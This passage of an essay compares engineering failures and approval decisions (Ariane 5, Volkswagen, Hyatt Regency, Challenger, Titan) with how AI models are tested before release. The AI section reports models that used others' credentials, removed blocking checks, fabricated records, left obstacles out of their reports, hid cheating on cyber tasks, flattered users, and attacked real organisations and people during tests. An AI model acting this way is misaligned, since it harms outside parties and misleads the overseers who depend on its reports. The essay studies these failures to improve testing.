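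The alignment function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the software converted it to a format that can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large and the backup guidance unit shut down. The active unit shut down about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. Having two units protected the rocket against a random breakdown in one, but not against an error in the identical software they ran.

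The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The programmers had considered this type of failure and identified seven variables that might become too large. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal-velocity number on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification.

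Two sets of tests could have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the guidance unit in harsher environments than Ariane 5 required, but never with the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Although engineers couldn't reproduce the rocket's acceleration on a bench, they could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals.

The second opportunity came in simulations of the whole flight, which used much of the real equipment. The original plan included real guidance units. In 1992 the project decided to replace them with software models, partly because the artificial signals would not be precise enough and partly because the units were already considered fully qualified after their own tests. The board considers the reasons technically valid but the decision risky. The system testers relied on the equipment tests to cover the guidance unit, but those tests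 didn't include the flight path.

Successful Ariane 4 flights were also falsely reassuring. The number could never reach the software's limit on Ariane 4, so those flights provided no evidence about Ariane 5, where it could. If the units had flown 60 times without this failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, but only for Ariane 4. When engineers later ran the guidance software with the real data from the failed flight, the same failure occurred.

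The rocket carried four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million. Tim Furniss reports in FlightGlobal that, according to the satellites' project manager, management refused to approve a system test when it decided to reuse the Ariane 4 equipment. The board recommended including flight-path data in specifications and test requirements, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission.

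### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators had accurate instruments and clear limits for testing Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the cars' software recognised the test and reduced emissions until it ended. To certify a car, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Every laboratory uses the same sequence so that the results are comparable, but this also makes the test easy for software to recognise.

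Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, mostly in California. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful air pollutants. The legal limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The researchers call the cars A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), from the researchers' own university, identifies the two worst as Volkswagens. The average results, in grams of NOx per kilometre, were:

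| | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification test | 0.022 | 0.016 | |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hilly country road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | |
| San Francisco streets | | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens met the limit comfortably in the laboratory. On the road, car A emitted 14 to 35 times the limit and car B emitted 8 to 19 times the limit.

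The portable instrument wasn't to blame. Thompson and colleagues ran it alongside the laboratory's equipment while car B was on the rollers. It measured 0.015 grams per kilometre over the certification test, against the laboratory's 0.018, so if anything it read slightly low.

Some other explanations also failed to account for the gap between laboratory and road. The cars showed no fault codes. Cold engines emit more NOx, but only the laboratory test included a cold start. Car A emitted 19% to 97% more NOx on runs in which its soot filter was cleaning itself, and heavy traffic contributed to the largest of those increases. Even a doubling is far too small to explain the gap.

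The road measurements alone didn't prove cheating. Car C, which performed well in cities, emitted almost ten times the limit in the hills. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, Car B met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. The researchers suggested ordinary reasons for its poor results elsewhere, such as a catalyst that was too small, or settings that saved the fluid used to clean the exhaust. They also warned against generalising from three cars. They took the good laboratory results as confirmation that the Volkswagens were "operating as intended", not knowing that Volkswagen had designed the cars to pass laboratory tests while emitting more on the road.

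The researchers had found a large difference that nobody could explain. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update, but further tests by California regulators showed only a limited improvement. Regulators kept pressing for an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

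The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes how the software recognised an emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car on rollers can follow the whole speed sequence while nobody turns the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When it detected a test, the software switched on the full emissions controls. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

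Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 to three charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

More laboratory tests would not have helped. By the 3/n rule, a thousand tests without a failure would have put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, yet every one of those cars broke emissions rules on the road. The 3/n rule assumes that a product behaves in the test as it does in use, and a product that can detect a test may not. Evaluation awareness in AI models raises the same concern. EPA afterwards began screening cars for software that detects tests. Varying the route, speeds and length of the drive makes a test harder to detect but also makes cars harder to compare. Regulators therefore have reason to keep the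 fixed test for comparing cars and add unpredictable ones to check whether its results hold on the road.

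## Controlling changes after the check and deciding whether to proceed

A check or test applies only to the design that went through it. If someone alters the design afterwards, the signed calculation may no longer apply to what the workshop builds. Change control is the rule that nobody may alter a checked design without checking the affected calculations again. Even when everyone follows this rule, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to start production.

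### A substitution that looks equivalent

Suppose the workshop making the footbridge's rods runs out of 16-millimetre bar after the check. It offers 14-millimetre bar in a stronger steel, which starts to stretch for good at 355 newtons per square millimetre instead of 275. The capacity hardly changes:

- 16-millimetre rod: 201 × 275 = about 55 kilonewtons
- 14-millimetre rod: 154 × 355 = about 55 kilonewtons

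If the rods are replaced with thinner ones made of stronger steel, they stretch 30% more under the same crowd, because stronger steel is no stiffer than ordinary steel. The deck may then bounce more. The stress in the rods also rises and falls by 30% more each time a crowd comes and goes, and stronger steel does little to protect a threaded end against fatigue. A busy engineer might approve the change over the phone because the strength calculation still holds, but somebody has to redo the calculations for movement and fatigue.

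The workshop couldn't know this without seeing the calculations, so the person who proposes a change shouldn't decide whether it is minor. A workable rule is to require a new check whenever something a calculation uses changes, such as a dimension, material, weight, connection, order of construction or intended use. The designer lists the affected calculations, redoes them and sends them to the original checker. Anyone who relies on the results also needs to know about the change, including the person who writes the maintenance manual. The workshop follows the old drawing until the checker signs.

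Offices often exempt small changes to limit paperwork. That's reasonable, but small changes add up. Five changes that each add 4% to the load raise it by 22% in total, though each is below a 5% limit. The limit should apply to the total change since the last full check.

### The braces that seemed to do nothing

The order of construction is easy to overlook because it doesn't alter the finished structure. In July 2011, the roof of an extension to FC Twente's football stadium in Enschede, the Netherlands, collapsed during construction, killing two people and injuring nine. Terwel (2021), in *Contributing human and organizational factors to the collapse of the FC Twente*, describes how workers had left out some of the bars that connected the roof's steel frames, to make room for the cranes, and had removed temporary braces to hang safety nets.

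Somebody approved the removal because the bracing wasn't under tension. But a brace against buckling carries almost no force until the frame starts to bow sideways, so it can seem useless until the collapse. Investigators calculated that with all the connecting bars in place, the frames would have buckled only at 12 times the actual load. Without the missing bars, the factor was 1.67. Any factor above 1 should have been enough in theory, but builders had forced some of the steel into position, and the resulting stresses may have used up part of the remaining strength.

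The same team had already built a similar extension successfully, and Terwel thinks the firms trusted each other too much to check properly. The steel contractor had planned six weeks for its work, but the main contractor's schedule allowed two. The steel contractor believed the main contractor had agreed to the new assembly plan, but the main contractor said it had never ordered the changes. The structural engineer was best placed to see the danger in the changed sequence, but communicated with the steel contractor only through the main contractor.

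### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways, one hung directly above the other, fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the approved design, continuous steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, and each walkway rested on nuts on the rods. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each rod with two, one hanging the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other hanging the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

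If P is the load that one walkway puts on one rod, the change had this effect:

| | One continuous rod | Two separate rods |
|---|---|---|
| Force in the rod above the fourth floor | 2P | 2P |
| Force in the rod below the fourth floor | P | P |
| Load on the second-floor connection | P | P |
| Load on the fourth-floor connection | P | 2P |

Only the last line changes, so an engineer who checked the rod sizes or added up the roof load would have found no difference.

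The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) put P at about 90 kilonewtons, using the weight of the walkways and the crowd that the building code required designers to allow for. Its engineers built copies of the connections and loaded them until they failed:

| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on a fourth-floor connection (kilonewtons) | 90 | 181 |
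| Strength expected under the code, with a safety factor of 1.67 | 151 | 302 |
| Estimated real strength | 91 | 83 |
| Real strength as a share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The original design therefore also fell far short of the code. But it would have held that evening, when only about 63 people were on the two walkways. At the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways' own weight contributed 84 kilonewtons and the people added 11. With continuous rods, that connection would have carried less than half of that combined load.

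The error began with confusion about who was designing the connection. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, testified that he had intended the fabricator to design it. But the final drawings left out loads that had appeared on his preliminary sketches, and the fabricator assumed the connection had already been designed.

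The fabricator then proposed the separate rods. The usual explanation is that a continuous rod would have needed threading along much of its length so that the nuts could be fitted halfway up. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, writes that Duncan approved the change and vouched for it without doing the calculation to confirm it.

The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the shop drawings, which are the fabricator's detailed drawings for making the parts. The stamps made the drawings look well checked, but nobody had calculated the connection. At the engineering firm, only a technician had reviewed the drawings, for sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required a more detailed check of connections whose failure would bring down the structure.

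The walkways may also have been heavier than their designers planned. On 4 April 1978, five days after the date on the structural framing plans, city officials and the architects agreed to encase the steel in gypsum board to protect it from fire. The board made up about 13% of a typical span's weight. The National Bureau of Standards couldn't determine whether anyone had adjusted the structure for this weight, and never obtained the original design calculations.

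There were later chances to find the weak connections. After part of the atrium roof fell during construction in October 1979, the architect asked the engineers to review the atrium's design. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld a finding of misconduct against Jack Gillum, the engineering firm's president, for failing to review it and misleading the owner and architect about this. Also in October 1979, according to the architect's log, fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium's connections. The engineering firm WJE mentions a report that a worker covering the walkways with drywall noticed a beam bending.

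Missouri revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and their firm. Gillum argued that engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design such connections. The court replied that he had accepted responsibility for the whole structure when he put his seal on the drawings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing assessed what would happen if a flight-control system malfunctioned, then made the system more powerful. The 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Software called MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed. It activated only when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow and the aircraft was also experiencing the strong g-forces of a tight manoeuvre. It could move the tail by at most 0.6°.

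In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5° per activation. Boeing also removed the requirement for high g-forces, so one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

Boeing reassessed part of this and concluded that a false activation at low speed would be no worse than one at high speed. It kept the hazard rating at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". But a 2019 NTSB review found that Boeing's simulator tests had only moved the tail as MCAS would. They left out the shaking control column and the false speed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor also caused. These simultaneous effects make it harder for a pilot to recognise that the tail is moving.

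Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within seconds and correct each activation, and therefore that repeated activations would be no worse than one. The usual assumption was a response time of about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

Some people who needed to know about the change also didn't hear about it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that test pilots at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they didn't. A Boeing pilot had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight crews' manual. His messages suggest he learned of the low-speed version only months later. Prosecutors charged him with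 fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it submitted to the FAA. Its engineers had assessed parts of the system in separate documents, which made it hard to see how the change to one part affected the others. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

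### What the person who signs needs to see

Somebody has to approve the opening of a bridge, the launch of a rocket or the release of an AI model. The footbridge's designer, independent checker and contractor each sign for their own work, and the council signs the decision to open it. The council needs the final calculations, drawings of the bridge as built, a list of all changes since the check, and a comparison of the test results with the predictions. It also needs a list of unresolved problems that names the person responsible for each.

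An engineer who disagrees should be able to write down the objection in their own words. Someone who understands the subject then answers it in writing, and both documents go to the person who makes the final decision, because a manager's summary may be too vague to convey the objection. Any signatory should be able to stop the opening, and nobody whose bonus depends on the opening date should be able to overrule them alone.

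### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, because the overnight forecast was well below freezing. Their company made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, in which rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. Cold rubber is slower to spring back into shape, so hot gas might escape through a joint when it flexed at ignition. The engineers wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. They had found the worst leakage so far after that launch.

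According to the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the disaster, NASA managers challenged the advice during a teleconference, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a short break to discuss it, and two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior manager then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

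Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, wouldn't sign the company's recommendation to launch, so another manager did. The NASA officials who made the final decision didn't hear about the dispute. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. This matters most when there is little evidence. No shuttle had been launched below 53°F, so nobody could show whether the seals would work or fail. A lack of data delays a launch if engineers have to prove it safe, but lets it go ahead if they have to prove it unsafe.

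Their evidence was better than it looked that night. The meeting's discussion focused on launches with damaged O-rings, and damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. The commission later added the launches without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is

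7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could see the data before it chose where to divide the launches. But it was a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers were following their usual practice when they demanded firm numbers on the evening before the launch, and that they did not knowingly break the rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the joint had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. Over the following years, they judged each new case against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

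Not everyone had become used to the damage. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the joint that summer, then waived it for each later flight. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued that Vaughan uses culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. NASA was a customer that Thiokol couldn't afford to lose, and Thiokol's managers could overrule its engineers.

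Vaughan's explanation better fits the years of accepted damage, and Perrow's better fits the last evening, when managers overruled engineers who had said no. The two explanations also imply different remedies. A written limit on acceptable damage, set before the first flight, would have made it harder to gradually accept more. On the last evening the engineers already had a limit, but they needed the power to enforce it.

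### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the company's chief executive.

OceanGate had tested scale models, put the hull in a pressure chamber and completed earlier dives to the wreck. But repeated loading can gradually damage carbon fibre, so a successful dive doesn't show that the hull will survive the next one. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that OceanGate hadn't ensured that anyone analysed how many dives the hull could be expected to survive.

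OceanGate relied instead on sensors that listened for cracking and measured how the hull deformed. It had withdrawn an earlier hull in 2019 because of damage. In July 2022, at the end of dive 80, people in the second hull heard a loud bang, and the measurements then shifted. The company kept diving without a proper inspection. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) calls the company's analysis of the sensor data flawed. Such readings can protect people only if the company decides beforehand which ones will stop the dives.

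The crew reported dropping two weights seven seconds before the implosion on dive 88. Dropping weights near the seabed was standard procedure, so the message isn't evidence that they had received a warning.

People inside and outside the company had raised concerns years earlier. In 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he wrote a critical report. He then filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal workplace safety agency. The U.S. Coast Guard calls the lack of a timely investigation a missed opportunity, and says that firings and the threat of being fired deterred others from speaking up. Also in 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush about his experimental approach.

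On expeditions, a mission director supposedly had authority over each dive, but OceanGate's leaders let money problems and customers' expectations take priority. Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes the investigators' finding that Rush "exerted full control over every facet" of operations and engineering decisions. He was also risking his own life, so he presumably believed that the hull was safe, but someone else still needed the power to stop a dive.

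No authority or classification society had registered, certified, inspected or classed the *Titan*. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, OceanGate exploited regulatory confusion and allowances for scientific work, and misrepresented its paying passengers as "mission specialists". The company had argued publicly in 2019 that explaining every innovation to an outside body would slow down development. Outside checks matter more with an unfamiliar material because there is less past experience to rely on, even though certification probably would have slowed development and existing rules weren't written for such a hull. OceanGate could also have put a full-size, unoccupied hull through repeated pressure cycles until it broke. That would have been expensive, but it would have given the company data for deciding when to retire the next hull.

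### What delay costs

A deadline can be compatible with safety. Robert Bea's Ship Structure Committee report counts schedule and economy as part of a ship's quality, along with safety, durability and fitness for service. Someone can always think of another check, but a ship that never sails is useless to its owner, however safe it is.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the town's footbridge will replace a crossing where one person drowns every two years. Waiting six months for another review would lead to 0.25 deaths on average. If the review halves the bridge's lifetime chance of collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and a collapse would kill 50 people, it prevents 0.0025 deaths on average. The delay would cause a hundred times as many expected deaths as the review prevents, unless the town can do the review while construction continues or make the old crossing safer in the meantime.

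That calculation depends on the estimated chance of collapse, which is too low if the design contains an undiscovered error. If the chance were 1 in 100, halving it would save 0.25 lives, the same number that would be lost because of the delay. The people who want to proceed should therefore explain where their estimate comes from. They should also say who would be harmed by each choice, since opening the bridge late may lose a manager a bonus, while a collapse could kill members of the public.

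### When to stop checking

For errors that cost only money, the comparison is fairly simple. Take the 100-step calculation that contained 1.6 errors on average, and suppose that each round of checking finds 60% of the errors still there. A round costs €20,000, and an error left in the design costs €200,000 on average to correct after construction:

| Round | Errors found on average | Loss avoided |
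|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | €192,000 |
| 2 | 0.38 | €77,000 |
| 3 | 0.15 | €31,000 |
| 4 | 0.06 | €12,000 |

Checking is worth its cost through the third round but not the fourth. Checkers tend to miss the same errors, so after the second round, a separate model or a load test might be more useful to the owner than a third person reading the same pages.

When an error can kill people, engineers need a minimum standard that can't be lowered to save time or money. The court in the Hyatt case held that the care an engineer owes rises in direct proportion to the potential for harm. Bea likewise recommended auditing the parts of a design that most affect its reliability. A team with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the parts whose failure would bring down the whole structure.

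A defensible stopping rule sets out these conditions before the results arrive. For the footbridge, it might read:

- An independent engineer has recalculated every part whose failure would drop the deck, including the bolts, from drawings of the bridge as built.
- The checker has signed off every change since the original check.
- Under the test load, every rod stretches within 10% of the prediction and returns to its original length. Otherwise the bridge stays shut until someone has explained the difference and the checker accepts the explanation.
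- Any engineer on the project can stop the opening with a specific written objection, and the independent checker decides whether the answer is good enough.
- The approval covers pedestrians only. The council must ask for a new one before it drives a snow plough across.

The bridge opens once it meets these conditions, even if someone can think of another test. The team can tighten the conditions whenever it learns of a new danger. To loosen them, even when an opening date is already set, the team needs the independent checker's agreement and new evidence about the bridge itself, such as a measurement showing that the steel is stronger than assumed.

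## How AI systems are tested before deployment and what the tests have missed

The council can write a stopping rule for its footbridge because engineers can calculate how far a sound rod should stretch. Developers of large AI models can't make a comparable calculation. They train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its responses score well, and nobody can work out from those numbers what it will do when a company leaves it in charge of a server overnight. So developers depend mostly on pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before releasing or using it. The tests can cover only a sample of the situations a model might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges.

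### From the first test to the release

Capability tests measure whether a model is able to do something dangerous. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, had reached "Critical", the top level, in cybersecurity. It then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

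OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was at that level. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Reaching the threshold didn't stop the release, because the threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be. A dangerous capability is like the demand in a strength calculation, and the safeguards are like the capacity. But a model's hacking ability and the strength of its safeguards have no common unit, so somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are enough.

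Companies' written policies leave a lot of room for that judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The policies also often leave unclear who can veto a release. The criteria are demanding, but a company that combined the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. The scores cover only written commitments, and companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

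Developers test a model's safeguards by having specialists try to get round them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. A method that makes the model do something it should refuse is called a jailbreak. OpenAI also retried old jailbreaks on Astra to check that they no longer worked. Many safety tests still consist of a single question, although a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer over a long conversation. Anthropic criticised such tests for this reason in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

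Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. Many involve agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's fixed tests measure, for example, whether an agent gets round an explicit refusal, exceeds its permissions or hides from the user that it couldn't finish the job. The company also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but customers can't tell from it how often Astra misbehaves.

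Fixed tests cover only failures that somebody has thought of, so OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for new ones. These audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

AI companies still do most of the testing themselves, but outsiders do some of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, often gets access to models before their launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 in June 2026 under another voluntary scheme, and the model launched two weeks later, Forkast reports. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside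 organisations assess its models from inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A developer then publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, includes some unflattering findings, such as that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A system card resembles the certificate that a bridge's designer signs, but the company that wants to release the model writes the card, and no independent checker has to countersign it.

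The company also decides whether to release a model, and can limit who gets access to particular features. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

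### A test that nobody expected a model to pass

Even a careful outside test can be hard to interpret. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network to test how well models can hack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The calculation used for the kettles gives a 95% lower limit of about 78% on its success rate.

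AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the model's ability, since more time, money or human help could only improve its results on this network. It is less clear what the result means for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits AISI reported: no human defenders were watching, some of the usual protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, so the test supports the claim that the newer models are better at hacking more strongly than the claim that they could get into a particular company.

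### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

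OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ratings. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake when it verified the Hubble mirror with the same instrument that had guided the polishing. People sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, so their ratings were poorly suited to detecting a model that agreed too much.

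Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked the testers to check for it, and no release test measured it. The company weighed the testers' vague concerns against good test results and decided to launch. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

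OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the testers hadn't named the problem and some were more concerned about tone and style. How informative their unease was also depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI hasn't published. But the company could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for examples and written a short test based on them. It has since added sycophancy tests to its review and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

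A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so deploying one is less final than building a bridge, where no builder could undo a mistake in 24 hours. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo what people did on its advice.

### Benchmarks with errors in them

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models, and it can contain errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution.

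OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it deliberately chose because models did badly on them. That was a sensible place to look, for the same reason that engineers should investigate a rod that stretches more than predicted.

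Other widely used measurements have also needed correcting. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A correction in March 2026 lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

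A mathematics benchmark that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which is a minor problem, mainly for the developer. The same flaw in a test of dangerous capabilities could make a model appear to fall below a threshold it has reached, and the developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Models can also get a good score without doing the task. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. Most didn't disclose it when asked. A tester who looks only at the final answer may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have, so someone also has to check how the model reached that answer.

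### Tests that reached real organisations

Unlike a load test on a closed footbridge, which endangers hardly anyone except the testers, a test of an AI model's hacking ability can harm outsiders if the barrier between the test and the internet fails, as happened several times in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

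Even a very rare fault is likely to occur in 141,000 runs. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 runs would appear about three times on average, but a reviewer who reads 300 of the records will almost certainly not see it.

KTVU lists similar incidents at other companies. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Another configuration mistake gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test by an outside firm, and the model broke into a company. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

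AISI had an incident too, in which agents took sustained action against real people outside the task in a small number of runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

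AISI replayed the situation with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, to check whether the agents had thought everything they met was part of the exercise. The model attacked just as often when researchers repeatedly told it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. In other cases it justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

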